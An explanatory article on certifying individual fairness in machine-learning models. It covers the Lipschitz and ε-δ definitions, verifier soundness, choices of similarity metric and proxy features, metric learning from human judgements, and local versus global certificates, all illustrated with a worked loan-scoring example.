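# Certifying individual fairness: how to prove that a model treats similar people similarly, and what the proof shows

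## What individual fairness requires and what a certificate adds

Individual fairness requires a model to give similar predictions to people who are similar for the task at hand, such as granting loans, shortlisting job applicants or setting bail. The main alternative is group fairness, a family of criteria that compare average outcomes or error rates between groups such as men and women. A certificate of individual fairness is a mathematical proof that a particular model meets the individual fairness requirement over a stated range of inputs. Since about 2020, researchers have written programs, called verifiers, that search for such proofs.

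Take two people who apply to the same bank for a loan. Both have an income of 0.6 and savings of 0.4, on scales that run from 0 to 1. They differ only in a protected attribute, meaning a characteristic such as race or sex that should not affect the decision. The bank computes

score = 0.6 × income + 0.3 × savings + 0.1 × group

where group is 0 for one applicant and 1 for the other, and it approves anyone who scores 0.5 or above. The applicant in group 0 scores 0.48 and gets a refusal. The applicant in group 1 scores 0.58 and gets the loan. No sensible lender would write group membership into a formula so openly, but the formula has the advantage that anyone can check a claim about it by hand.

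### The Lipschitz definition

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, gave the idea its standard mathematical form. They start from a similarity metric d, a rule that gives the distance between two people for the purpose of one decision; a small distance means that the two should get like treatment. (Where the metric comes from is a hard problem in its own right, and they expected a regulator or a civil rights organisation to supply it.) Their classifier M does not answer yes or no. It assigns each person a probability for every possible outcome, and the actual decision is a draw from those probabilities. The classifier is fair if, for every pair of people x and y,

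D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

where D is a distance between two probability distributions. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition: the outputs may not lie further apart than the inputs.

With only two outcomes, the simplest choice of D is the gap between the two approval probabilities. If two applicants are 0.1 apart under the metric and the bank approves one with probability 0.7, it must approve the other with probability between 0.6 and 0.8. Dwork and colleagues also considered a stricter D that compares probabilities by their ratio. At a distance of 0.1, the two applicants' probabilities of each outcome can differ by a factor of at most e^0.1, about 1.105. Because this limit applies to refusals as well as approvals, the second applicant's approval probability must be between about 0.67 and 0.73.

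The bank in the example fails under either choice. A metric that ignores group puts the two applicants at distance zero, so they should have the same probability of approval, but the bank gives one a probability of 0 and the other a probability of 1.

Individual fairness is defined with probabilities because a fixed cut-off gives some nearly identical people opposite answers. Suppose an applicant's savings stay fixed while the income rises little by little. The answer flips from no to yes at a single point, and the people just either side of it are almost identical but get outcomes as far apart as possible. Multiplying d by a larger constant does not help, because one can always pick a closer pair. Zuo and Khalili (2026), in *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification*, proved a version of this for applicants who can spend resources to improve their features before the decision. They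 showed that a fixed cut-off violates the rule for some pair, whatever constant the rule allows, provided that the score responds to changes in the features. Wu, Chen and Liu (2022), in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization*, showed that drawing at random from a short list of yes-or-no classifiers reduces the problem but does not remove it. If the inputs form a continuous space and at least one of k classifiers gives both answers, the probability of a yes still jumps by about 1/k between some close pair.

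The remedy is to draw the cut-off at random from a continuous range. Suppose the bank picks a number between 0 and 1, all values equally likely, and approves everyone who scores above it. The probability of approval then equals the score, and a slightly higher income brings a slightly better chance. Zuo and Khalili worked out that the draw must be spread out enough for the cut-off's probability density never to exceed the allowed constant divided by the steepest rate at which the score changes with the features. A narrow range brings back much of the sharp jump in approval chances. If the bank draws only between 0.4 and 0.6, scores of 0.48 and 0.58 give approval chances of 40% and 90%.

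Randomising removes only the sharp jump at the threshold. Even under the widest lottery, the two applicants have chances of 48% and 58%, because the formula still gives weight to group. Under the metric, their chances should be equal. Randomising also means that the same person can apply twice and get different answers, which Wu and colleagues count as a kind of unfairness in itself. Dwork and colleagues had online advertising in mind, and few people would object to a lottery over which advertisement they see, but a lottery over mortgages is harder to defend.

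A bank also satisfies the definition if it refuses everybody, approves everybody, or tosses the same coin for each applicant, because the left-hand side of the inequality is then always zero. In their Harvard lecture notes, *Fairness in Machine Learning*, Procaccia and de Raaij (2026) remark that such a classifier would probably be useless, since its predictions have nothing to do with the data. Dwork and colleagues dealt with this by posing an optimisation problem, which is to find the classifier with the lowest expected loss among all those that satisfy the condition. The loss measures how bad each outcome is for the organisation making the decision. A proof of individual fairness therefore shows that a model's decisions are consistent, but someone has to measure separately whether they are any good.

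### The ε-δ form

Most verifiers work with a variant that has two explicit tolerances. John, Vijaykeerthy and Saha (2020), in *Verifying Individual Fairness in Machine Learning Models*, used it for what they describe as the first technique for verifying individual fairness in machine learning models. For every pair of valid inputs x and x′,

if d(x, x′) ≤ ε, then |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ δ.

Epsilon (ε) is the largest distance at which two people count as similar, and delta (δ) is the largest difference allowed between their outputs. The model's output f(x) is usually a score or a predicted probability, so the model doesn't need to randomize its decisions. If the output is a plain class label, the natural choice is δ = 0, which requires similar people to get the same label. A pair of similar inputs whose outputs differ by more than δ is a counterexample.

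Benussi, Patane and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks*, call the ε-δ form a slight variation on the Lipschitz property, while a review by Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026), *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, presents the two as equivalent. "Slight variation" is more accurate, because a model that satisfies the Lipschitz condition with constant L also satisfies the ε-δ form with δ = L × ε, but the converse is not true. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the ε-δ form that verifiers use lets scores differ by 0.05 between two people who are only 0.001 apart. The matching Lipschitz condition, with L = 0.5, would allow a difference of at most 0.0005. The ε-δ form also sets no direct limit on a pair 0.11 apart, because that distance is greater than ε.

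If "similar" people can differ even slightly in income, any yes-or-no model with a cut-off gives opposite answers to similar people just above and just below it, so no proof can cover every pair unless the model gives everyone the same answer. Work on class labels often avoids this problem by narrowing what counts as similar. In *FairQuant*, Kim, Wang and Wang (2024) count two people as similar only if they match on everything except a protected attribute, and require the model to put them in the same class. John and colleagues point out that this is a special case of their definition, with unlimited variation in the protected attribute and none in the other features.

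In the loan example, the result depends on whether one checks the score or the decisions. Two applicants who differ only in group always have scores exactly 0.1 apart, so the score passes with δ = 0.1. The decisions fail because the bank refuses the applicant in group 0 and approves the counterpart in group 1 whenever 0.6 × income + 0.3 × savings is at least 0.4 but less than 0.5. If incomes and savings were spread evenly over their ranges, that would affect one applicant in six.

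### Why group criteria are not enough

Group criteria are more common in practice, partly because they need no similarity metric. Statistical parity, also called demographic parity, requires that each group receive positive decisions at the same rate. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced equalised odds, which requires equal rates of positive decisions across groups among people with the same true outcome. In lending, applicants who would repay must have the same chance of getting a loan in every group, and applicants who would default must also have the same chance in every group.

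Dwork and colleagues gave three examples of decisions that satisfy parity but are plainly unfair to individuals. One is the self-fulfilling prophecy, in which a firm that wants to exclude a minority invites the required share of minority candidates to interview but deliberately picks unqualified ones. The firm then uses their poor performance to justify later discrimination. They also mention a milder variant that apparently occurs in hiring, where auditors check that a firm interviews enough minority candidates but pay less attention to whether it invites the best of them. A firm can produce the same bad track record without malice if it picks minority candidates at random rather than by their qualifications.

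A Lipschitz condition with a reasonable metric prevents the manoeuvre. Under such a metric, strong minority candidates are close to strong majority candidates, so the firm has to give them a similar chance of an interview.

Procaccia and de Raaij give an example with two groups of four people, each with two qualified and two unqualified members. The classifier is right about everyone in one group and wrong about everyone in the other. It accepts half of each group, so parity holds. It violates equalised odds, because it accepts all the qualified people in one group and none in the other. But equalised odds still compares averages, and a model can match every rate while giving opposite answers to two nearly identical people. Individual fairness, in turn, guarantees parity only when the metric places the two groups close together.

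### Tests and certificates

A regulator can test whether a model is individually fair by running it on chosen pairs of inputs and looking for violations. Bowen, Price and colleagues did this with large language models in *Understanding LLM behavior in regulated financial tasks*. They took 1,000 real US mortgage applications, set the applicant's race to Black or white and the credit score to 640, 715 or 790, and asked the model for a decision and an interest rate. The six versions of each application produced 6,000 answers from their baseline model, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which has since been superseded. The model recommended more denials and higher rates for Black applicants than for white applicants with otherwise identical applications. Black applicants would have needed credit scores about 52 points higher to match the white approval rate.

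Some later models have passed a similar test. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) tested Google's open-weight model Gemma 3 on 1,500 pairs of synthetic mortgage applications that were identical except for racially associated names. They found no difference in approval rates or in the model's confidence. But the model's internal activations still differed systematically between the two sets of names, and injecting that difference back into the middle layers reversed nearly all the targeted decisions. The effect was strong in one direction and weak in the other. They could also train the model to be consistently biased by adjusting fewer than 6,000 parameters. A certificate would not protect against such retraining, because it holds only for the model that the verifier examined. The results do show that passing a set of paired tests reveals little about how the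 same system behaves under slightly different conditions.

Testing can prove that a model is unfair, since one counterexample is enough, but it cannot prove that a model is fair while any pairs remain untested. Suppose the bank cut the weight on group from 0.1 to 0.001. The decision would depend on group for about one applicant in 600, again assuming evenly spread incomes and savings, and an auditor who tried 100 random applicants would have an 85% chance of finding no counterexample. John and colleagues reviewed the testing tools available in 2020, some of which use far better search methods than random sampling, and concluded that none guarantees the absence of bias.

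A certificate is a proof that no violation exists within a stated scope, for a stated model, metric, ε and δ. When there are few possible inputs, checking every pair is enough. Kim and colleagues describe a toy hiring model with five possible interview scores, six possible values for years of experience, and two genders. That gives 30 pairs that differ only in gender, and the check finds a counterexample in which a woman with an interview score of 1 and three years of experience gets a yes and a man with the same values gets a no. With continuous features, even one person's neighbourhood, the set of all inputs that count as similar to that person, is infinite, and a proof has to cover all of it. For the loan score, subtracting the score with group 0 from the score with group 1 cancels the income and savings terms and leaves 0.1, for every income and every level of savings. Benussi and colleagues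 express the general task as a maximisation: find the largest output gap between any two inputs within distance ε, and compare it with δ.

Algebra by hand stops working once the model is a neural network. A neural network is a function made of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies a fixed non-linear function to the sum. In a rectified linear unit (ReLU), that function is max(0, z), where z is the sum, so a positive sum stays unchanged and a negative one becomes zero. A proof has to account for every combination of these two cases that can occur across the network.

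*NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) presents a verifier that passes a whole region of inputs through the network layer by layer and computes a set that contains every output the region can produce. Tumlin and colleagues contrast this with statistical auditing, which covers only the auditor's finite dataset. Dwork and colleagues had already noted that their framework could be used to certify fairness as well as enforce it, even when the metric relies on data that the classifier never receives.

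### Sound and complete verifiers

The value of a certificate depends on whether the verifier is sound and complete. A verifier is sound if its "fair" verdicts are always correct. It is complete, as John and colleagues use the term, if it always finishes with either a proof or a real counterexample.

Many verifiers are sound but not complete, because they compute an upper bound on the maximum gap instead of its exact value. Suppose the true maximum for the loan score is 0.1 and a verifier can only prove that it is at most 0.12. The verifier correctly certifies the model for δ = 0.15 but cannot certify it for δ = 0.11, although the model meets that requirement too. A failure to certify is therefore weak evidence of unfairness unless it comes with a counterexample. Underestimating the maximum is much worse, because a verifier that put it at 0.08 would falsely certify the model for δ = 0.09.

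Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that never certifies anything is sound, but combining it with completeness is hard. John and colleagues observe that no algorithm can decide individual fairness for every program. They also prove that even for models as simple as a quadratic polynomial, the problem is NP-hard, which in practice means intractable in the worst case. Their verifiers for more complex models are sound but not complete.

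Even a sound verdict applies only to the verifier's representation of the model. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) shows that a verifier whose mathematics is correct can still reach a wrong verdict, by exploiting differences between a network in full-precision arithmetic and the same network as an organisation runs it.

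## Choosing the similarity measure

A certificate holds for one similarity metric, and a change of metric can turn a pass into a fail while the model stays exactly as it was. The options run from a rule short enough to print on an application form to a neural network that nobody can read. (Most of them are not metrics in the mathematician's sense, because they put different people at distance zero. For people who differ only in race, that is the intention.)

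### Six kinds of measure

The simplest choice lets the protected attribute vary and keeps everything else fixed:

d(x, x′) = 0 if x and x′ agree on every unprotected feature, and ∞ if they do not.

The two loan applicants with an income of 0.6 and savings of 0.4, one from each group, are at distance zero. An applicant with an income of 0.61 is infinitely far from both, so a certificate does not cover how the bank treats that person compared with them.

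John and colleagues used only this version in their experiments. One of their counterexamples came from a linear model that predicts whether a person earns $50,000 a year or more. It predicted that a 60-year-old married white man with a bachelor's degree, who works eight hours a week in a professional job, earns that much. When they changed his race from "White" to "Other", the prediction flipped. Readers can understand such a pair without any mathematics. The proof is also comparatively easy, because the two people share all their unprotected features, which leaves the verifier fewer unknowns to search over.

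The general definition in the same paper gives each feature, or each set of features, its own threshold. Two people are similar if

|xᵢ − x′ᵢ| ≤ εᵢ for every feature i.

Suppose the bank allows differences of up to 0.02 in income, up to 0.05 in savings and any difference in group. An applicant with income 0.60 and savings 0.40 in group 0 is then similar to one with income 0.61 and savings 0.37 in group 1, and their scores are 0.48 and 0.577. The largest possible gap in scores between two similar applicants is 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.127. A lender can still explain these thresholds to a customer, and they give a solver linear constraints, which are among the easiest to handle.

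Separate thresholds take no account of how differences add up. Two people at the limit on twenty features count as similar, just like two people at the limit on one. A weighted distance combines the differences into a single number:

d(x, x′) = (Σ θᵢ |xᵢ − x′ᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

Here θᵢ is the weight on feature i, and protected attributes get a weight of zero. With p = 1, the formula adds up the weighted differences. Suppose income has a weight of 1 and savings a weight of 0.5, and two applicants have incomes of 0.60 and 0.62 and savings of 0.40 and 0.36. The distance between them is 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.04, so they are similar if ε = 0.05. Whoever chooses these weights has to justify counting a difference in income twice as much as the same difference in savings.

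Proofs also become a little looser. For most weighted distances, Benussi and colleagues replace the region of similar people with a box that encloses it. In the loan example, the box allows income to differ by 0.05 and savings by 0.1 at the same time, although such a pair is twice as far apart as ε permits. The true maximum gap in the score is 0.13, but the box gives 0.16. A certificate that covers the box is still correct, but the model can't be certified this way if δ is between 0.13 and 0.16, even though it meets the requirement.

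The Mahalanobis distance also takes account of correlations between features:

d(x, x′) = √((x − x′)ᵀ S (x − x′))

S is a table of numbers with one row and one column per feature. The diagonal numbers act as weights, and the others control how differences in two features reinforce or offset each other. In the classic version, S is the inverse of the features' covariance matrix. Suppose income and savings, both measured in standard deviations, have a correlation of 0.8. Two people who differ by 0.1 in both, in the same direction, are about 0.11 apart. If one has 0.1 more income but 0.1 less savings than the other, they are about 0.32 apart, because that combination is unusual. The straight-line distance would be about 0.14 in both cases.

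For fairness work, analysts choose S so that differences associated with the protected attribute count for little or nothing. The resulting measure is hard to interpret. The Adult dataset, a standard collection of US income records, has 40 features in the form that Benussi and colleagues used, so S has 820 separate entries. The region of similar people is a tilted ellipsoid, which they again enclose in a box.

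An embedding goes further and measures distance after a transformation:

d(x, x′) = d̂(φ(x), φ(x′))

The function φ, often a neural network, turns each input into a new list of numbers, and d̂ is one of the simpler distances. Suppose φ multiplies income by savings. An applicant with income 0.6 and savings 0.4 and another with income 0.4 and savings 0.6 both get 0.24, so the distance between them is zero, although their loan scores differ by 0.06 when both are in the same group. Text needs a step like this because two CVs have no matching columns of numbers to compare. Benussi and colleagues tried an embedding with ten units and describe it as more flexible but harder to interpret. The verifier has to analyze φ as well as the model.

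A regulator might prefer logical rules. For example, two applicants could count as similar, regardless of group, if they have the same employment status, their savings differ by at most 0.05, and their incomes differ by at most 0.03, or by at most 0.01 if both have savings below 0.1. Under this rule, two employed people with incomes of 0.60 and 0.62 are similar if both have savings of 0.4, but not if both have savings of 0.05. Anyone can read the rule and propose an amendment. However, each "if" or "or" may split the proof into separate cases, and ten independent two-way conditions can produce 1,024 cases. A yes-or-no rule also fits only the ε-δ form of individual fairness, since the Lipschitz form needs graded distances.

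### When a permitted feature stands in for group

The easiest metric to read is also the easiest to satisfy without being fair. Suppose the bank removes group from its formula and uses postcode instead:

score = 0.6 × income + 0.3 × savings + 0.1 × postcode

Postcode is 0 or 1, and 90% of group 1 but only 10% of group 0 live in postcode 1. Changing an applicant's group no longer changes the score, so the bank gets a perfect certificate, with δ = 0, under the metric that lets only the protected attribute vary. But the postcode term adds an average of 0.09 to the scores of group 1 and 0.01 to those of group 0. Among applicants with equal income and savings, the groups' average scores still differ by 0.08, four-fifths of the original gap.

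The decisions look worse. An applicant with an income of 0.6 and savings of 0.4 scores 0.48 in postcode 0 and 0.58 in postcode 1. The cut-off is 0.5, so the bank approves only those in postcode 1, who make up 90% of such applicants from group 1 and 10% of those from group 0.

Postcode is a proxy, a permitted feature that carries information about a protected attribute. Experiments by John and colleagues show how easily a model can get this kind of certificate. They trained linear models on four datasets, once with the original data and once with the protected attribute set to zero for everybody. Their verifier found a counterexample for every model trained on the original data and certified every model trained on the altered data, while test accuracy changed by at most two percentage points. A linear model trained on a column of zeros ignores that column, so it can be certified whatever the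 other columns contain.

*Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) describes a case at St George's Hospital Medical School. The school built a screening system from records of earlier manual decisions, in which staff had rejected applications with spelling and grammar mistakes. Applicants whose first language was not English made more of these mistakes, and the system learned to associate race, birthplace and address with a lower chance of acceptance. The association persisted after the applicants' English had improved. Testing the system by changing only an applicant's race would have missed whatever it inferred from birthplace and address.

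The verifier can expose the problem if the metric gives postcode a low enough weight. Under the weighted distance from before, with ε = 0.05, δ = 0.05 and a postcode weight of zero, two applicants with income 0.6 and savings 0.4 in different postcodes are at distance zero. Their scores differ by 0.1, which exceeds δ, so the verifier can report them as a counterexample. With a postcode weight of 0.2, the same two applicants are 0.2 apart, which is more than ε, so they no longer count as similar. The largest score gap between similar applicants is then only 0.03, and the model passes.

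Benussi and colleagues use data to decide which differences between people the metric should ignore, following a method that Yurochkin, Bower and Sun developed for training fair models. They train a simple model to predict the protected attribute from the other features. They then choose S so that differences along the direction defined by the model's weights do not add to the distance. If postcode is the only feature that helps predict the protected attribute, the resulting metric ignores postcode, as it should.

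If group 1 also has higher incomes, the learned direction combines income with postcode. Suppose the predictor's weight on income is half its weight on postcode, and its weight on savings is zero. Two applicants who differ only in postcode are then about 0.45 apart, far outside ε. But an applicant in postcode 1 is at distance zero from one in postcode 0 whose income is lower by 0.5, which is half the scale. The loan model still fails, because those two applicants' scores differ by 0.4. However, the counterexample depends mainly on an income gap that most lenders would consider a good reason to treat people differently, so someone has to inspect the learned direction before relying on it.

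### Pairs that describe impossible people

The more freely features can vary, the more a verifier has to check combinations of values that no real person could have. Changing an applicant's sex from female to male, with everything else fixed, may produce a man with two pregnancies on his medical record. If total savings and savings at this bank have separate thresholds, an applicant can have more savings at the bank than in total. Some datasets also combine attributes in one column. German Credit, a widely used set of loan records, does this with sex and marital status, so John and colleagues let both vary when they let that column vary.

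Including impossible pairs cannot make a certificate false, because a proof that covers both real and imaginary people covers the real ones. But a model may fail certification because of a counterexample that no actual applicant could match, and its owner may then give up accuracy to fix a fault that affects nobody.

John and colleagues suggest adding constraints based on knowledge of the field, such as "savings at this bank cannot exceed total savings". Their method can handle linear constraints without changes, but the paper reports no experiments with them. Each constraint also removes people from the scope of the certificate. For example, the plausible rule that nobody has worked for more years than their age minus 18 leaves out everyone who started work at 16.

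Constraints can even make a certificate meaningless. Suppose everyone in group 1 lived in postcode 1 and everyone in group 0 lived in postcode 0. Changing only a person's group would then always produce a combination of group and postcode that no real person has. A constraint that excluded such combinations would leave no pairs to check, so the bank would pass however its model treated the two groups. In such a city, a comparison between real people from different groups has to let postcode change as well.

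### Learning a metric from human judgements

Someone still has to decide how much each difference between people should count. Dwork and colleagues left this to regulators and civil rights organisations, but nine years later Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues knew of no widely accepted metric for most tasks (*Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data*, 2020). One alternative is to ask people about particular cases and infer a metric from their answers.

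*Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (Ilvento, 2019) develops the theory for a "human fairness arbiter", a fair-minded person who knows the field and can recognise similarity without having to define it. The arbiter answers easy questions, such as whether person a is closer to b or to c, and hard ones, which ask for the numerical distance between two people. The aim is to ask as few hard questions as possible.

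Ilvento's main observation is that individual fairness only requires a learned metric never to overestimate distances. An underestimate makes the condition stricter, so a model that satisfies it also satisfies the condition under the arbiter's true metric. (Setting every distance to zero would be a useless underestimate, since everyone would then have to get the same treatment, so Ilvento also measures how much of the original distance survives.)

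The method starts with one reference person r. If the arbiter puts x at distance 0.3 from r and y at distance 0.1, then by the triangle inequality x and y must be at least 0.2 apart. The difference between the two distances therefore never exceeds the true distance between x and y. Easy questions are enough to sort everybody by distance from r, and a small number of hard questions then attach numbers to the sorted list. Sorting 1,000 people takes roughly 10,000 easy questions, or about 28 hours of work for one reference person at ten seconds per question.

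One reference person is rarely enough. Two people who are both 0.3 from the reference person may be identical or as much as 0.6 apart, but the method records their distance as zero. Ilvento therefore uses several reference people and keeps the largest underestimate for each pair. Even then, the learned metric may place person a closer to c than to b when every arbiter would judge a closer to b.

A certificate can allow for a known error in the metric. If the learned distances exceed the arbiter's by at most α, then any two people the arbiter places within ε of each other are within ε + α in the learned metric, and a certificate at ε + α covers them. But for people outside the original sample, Ilvento's guarantee allows a small fraction of pairs to exceed that limit. A proof that holds for all pairs under the learned metric may therefore hold for only most pairs under the arbiter's.

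Kim, Reingold and Rothblum (2018), in *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness*, imagine a panel of experts who score a random sample of pairs. They accept that such a sample cannot guarantee fairness for every pair when the metric can take any form. Instead, they guarantee that in each of a large collection of comparison sets, the average difference in treatment is at most the average distance plus a small tolerance.

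All of this assumes that human judgements of similarity fit a metric. Bechavod, Jung and Wu (2020) point out in *Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning* that these judgements may violate the triangle inequality. Suppose the arbiter judges x and y to be 0.3 and 0.1 from r but only 0.05 from each other. Ilvento's rule, which is meant never to overestimate a distance, returns 0.2 for x and y. That is four times the arbiter's figure, so the rule permits differences in treatment that the arbiter would reject. Bechavod and colleagues use no metric and learn instead from people's feedback about unfair decisions.

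Ilvento's paper contains no human study, but *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data with Human Supervision* (Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2019) reports one. COMPAS is a tool that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The researchers recruited 29 people in the US who said they had served on a jury, and kept the answers of 20 after checks on attention and speed. Each participant read descriptions of the same 200 Florida defendants, rated on a five-point scale how likely each was to commit another crime within two years, and decided whether to grant bail.

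Wang and colleagues inferred similarity from respondents' ratings of defendants, not from direct comparisons between them. They assumed that a respondent who gave two defendants the same or nearby ratings considered them similar. They then fitted Mahalanobis distances by three methods, each time using 140 defendants for training and 60 for testing. The learned metrics were slightly better than ordinary distance at predicting a defendant's rating from those of the five nearest neighbours, and clearly better at predicting which of two defendants was closer to a third.

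Wang and colleagues also trained one of the methods on the COMPAS tool's own scores. Their figures show a modest improvement, although they describe it as large. Ordinary distance got 31% to 40% of the three-way comparisons wrong, depending on how far apart the scores had to be. The best learned metric got 29% to 38% wrong, and most of the differences were no larger than the stated margins of error.

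It is also doubtful that the study captured judgements about fairness. Respondents earned a bonus for each bail decision that matched what the defendant later did, which rewarded them for predicting behaviour rather than for considering who deserved equal treatment. They also disagreed widely about whether to grant bail at a given level of risk. Among defendants they rated extremely likely to reoffend, some respondents granted bail to nobody and one granted it to 76.5%.

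### Learning a metric from data

Mukherjee and colleagues offer two methods that can use human judgements but do not need them. The first, FACE, starts with groups of examples that ought to be equivalent for the task, such as first names in CV screening. It represents each example as a list of numbers from an existing embedding. If the members of a group are equivalent, the main directions in which their numbers vary must be irrelevant to the task. FACE finds those directions and builds a Mahalanobis distance that ignores them.

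The second method, EXPLORE, starts with pairs labelled comparable or not comparable. It assumes that the probability of the label "comparable" is 2 / (1 + eᵈ), where d is the squared Mahalanobis distance. The probability is 100% at d = 0, about 54% at d = 1 and under 10% at d = 3. EXPLORE then looks for the matrix that makes the observed labels most likely.

FACE makes better use of clean data than EXPLORE, but it depends on people being grouped correctly. If the members of a group also differ in something relevant, such as skill, FACE may discard that difference too. Mukherjee and colleagues prove that part of FACE's error shrinks as the number of examples grows, but the part caused by such differences may not. They recommend EXPLORE where people disagree about who is comparable.

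The researchers tested FACE and EXPLORE on word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers and pick up prejudices from the text they are trained on. FACE learned from 1,200 popular baby names in New York City. EXPLORE learned from 50,000 pairs of names, labelled comparable, and 50,000 pairs of a positive and a negative word, labelled incomparable. Under ordinary distance, tests found seven unwanted associations, for example between African-American names and unpleasant words. With EXPLORE, and with FACE set to ignore 50 directions, five of the seven were no longer statistically significant. Harmless associations, such as flowers with pleasant words, remained. Neither method removed the link between men and mathematics. The researchers attributed this to having used only names.

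A second experiment used the Adult data, where the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000. Mukherjee and colleagues labelled a man and a woman comparable if both earned above that amount or both earned below it, and labelled any two people on opposite sides of it incomparable. They fitted EXPLORE to these labels, removed the direction that best predicted gender, and trained two versions of a model to be fair under the resulting metric, one with gender as an input and one without.

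| Model | Balanced accuracy | Consistency when gender or race changes | Consistency when marital status changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 82.9% | 86.5% | 84.8% |
| Fair training, with gender as an input | 79.4% | 98.7% | 96.6% |
| Fair training, without gender | 78.9% | 99.3% | 93.3% |

Consistency here is the share of people whose prediction stays the same, and balanced accuracy gives equal weight to high and low earners. Consistency rises substantially, while balanced accuracy falls by three or four points. But no one judged whether the people in any of these pairs were similar. If an employer paid a woman $45,000 and a man $55,000 for the same work, the labels mark them as incomparable, and the metric is trained on a difference that anyone checking for fairness ought to question. Kim, Reingold and Rothblum raise the same concern about using credit scores to measure similarity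 between borrowers, since the scores may reflect past discrimination.

### Objections to the metric

Fleisher, in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, argues that these difficulties are more than practical, and that they limit what individual fairness can do even if the mathematics is perfect. (A separate argument in the same paper is that similar treatment does not guarantee fairness.)

One objection is that arbiters have biases they are not aware of. These biases are systematic, so asking more people does not average them away. If every arbiter places applicants from group 1 a distance of 0.1 too far from their true counterparts in group 0, the average over a thousand arbiters will have the same error, and the Lipschitz condition will permit a gap of 0.1 between the counterparts' chances. Ilvento had discussed implicit bias in metric learning, although Fleisher knew of no work that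 explicitly did so. Ilvento proposed asking arbiters whether a sensitive feature should affect a judgement. If they say no, other arbiters judge the same applicants with that feature removed or altered, and a different judgement suggests bias. Ilvento calls this "by no means a complete solution", and it would do little about bias triggered by proxies for the feature that remain in the file.

Fleisher also argues that a metric presupposes the moral judgements that individual fairness is meant to supply. Two universities might both use race in admissions. One has a hostile environment in which Black students do badly, and its system favours white applicants because they are more likely to succeed there. The other adds points to Black applicants' SAT scores because the test may be biased and these applicants have less access to preparation, so it treats a white applicant with 1400 and a Black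 applicant with 1250 as similar. Each system satisfies the Lipschitz condition under some metric, and the condition does not determine which metric is right. Both systems would fail under the metric that frees only the protected attribute. Fleisher concludes that individual fairness cannot define fairness, though it may still help to collect people's existing moral judgements and find decisions that conflict with them.

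Dwork and colleagues anticipated part of this. Ideally, they say, the metric expresses the truth about who is similar, and otherwise it is society's best available approximation. They assume that it is public and open to discussion and continual refinement, and they note that lenders and colleges already use metrics implicitly, for instance in credit scores. This means the moral judgement still comes first, but a public metric lets others challenge it. For example, a critic of the loan model can argue that postcode should have a weight of zero, and the bank has to respond to the objection.

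That is a good defence of thresholds, weights and logical rules. It is a much weaker defence of a matrix with 820 entries or a neural network, because a bank can publish either one and the public still could not usefully discuss it. If outsiders have to trust the certificate, this seems a strong reason to accept a cruder metric that people can read.

Fleisher's last objection to the metric is that some values have no common scale. In one example, an admissions committee cannot choose between Bridget, who has volunteered for charity, and Claire, who has won science competitions and has the same grades and test scores as Bridget. Claire then retakes the SAT and gains 20 points. The committee still cannot choose between the two applicants, although it would prefer Claire with the new score to Claire with the old one. Fleisher infers that Bridget is at a distance of almost zero from both versions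 of Claire, while the two versions are further apart than the sum of those distances. No metric can fit these distances because they violate the triangle inequality.

The weak step is inferring that the distance between Bridget and Claire is almost zero because the committee cannot choose between them. They might be very different candidates whom the committee finds hard to rank, and a large distance between them would break no rule. But it would let the college give one of them a much better chance than the other, which is hard to justify if the committee has no preference. Giving up the triangle inequality, which Dwork and colleagues say their definition does not strictly need, would not help either. If the model must give Bridget almost the same chance as each version of Claire, it must also give the two Claires almost the same chance as each other, so the extra 20 points can barely raise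 Claire's chance.

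## Fixing the scope and the tolerances

Once a metric is chosen, someone still has to decide which people a certificate covers and choose values for ε and δ. A poor choice can make the certificate impossible to obtain, or so easy to obtain that nearly every model gets one.

### Local, global and population claims

For a person x, let Δ(x) be the largest difference between x's output and the output of anyone similar:

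Δ(x) = the maximum of |f(x) − f(x′)| over all x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε

A local certificate proves that Δ(x) ≤ δ for one given person. A global certificate proves it for every x in the input space, so it covers every pair of similar inputs. A population certificate proves either that the average of Δ(x) over some population is at most δ, or that Δ(x) ≤ δ for a stated share of that population.

A global certificate gives everyone a local one, but the reverse need not hold, as Zhang and Sun (2025) point out in *Correct-By-Construction*. Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, give an example small enough to check by hand. They study robustness, the requirement that small changes to an input leave the prediction unchanged, which has the same mathematical form as individual fairness. Their model, trained on five examples, has a single feature and outputs 1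 when that feature is at least about 0.6946, and 0 otherwise.

| Example | Model's answer | Distance to the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0 | 0.6946 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.3946 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.2946 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.0054 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 0.3054 |

With ε = 0.005, all five examples pass the local check. But the inputs 0.694 and 0.695 are only 0.001 apart and get opposite answers, so the global claim is false. Izza and Marques-Silva go too far when they conclude that efforts to certify robustness are "necessarily futile", because each of the five local certificates is true. However, these certificates are not evidence about anybody else.

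In *CertiFair*, Khedr and Shoukry (2022) found a similar contrast in a neural network trained on the Adult income data. When similar people could differ by up to 0.02 on a numerical feature, local checks succeeded for 89% of people in the data, while global checks succeeded for only 7% of the possible combinations of categorical features, such as occupation and marital status. At 0.1, the figures were almost 100% and 66%, again as shares of people and of combinations respectively.

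The results are also odd because they show better performance at 0.1 than at 0.02. *Fair Training of Decision Tree Classifiers* (2021) notes that a model that is fair under a broad definition of similarity is also fair under any narrower one. The same network should therefore do at least as well at 0.02 as at 0.1, so something else probably changed between the runs.

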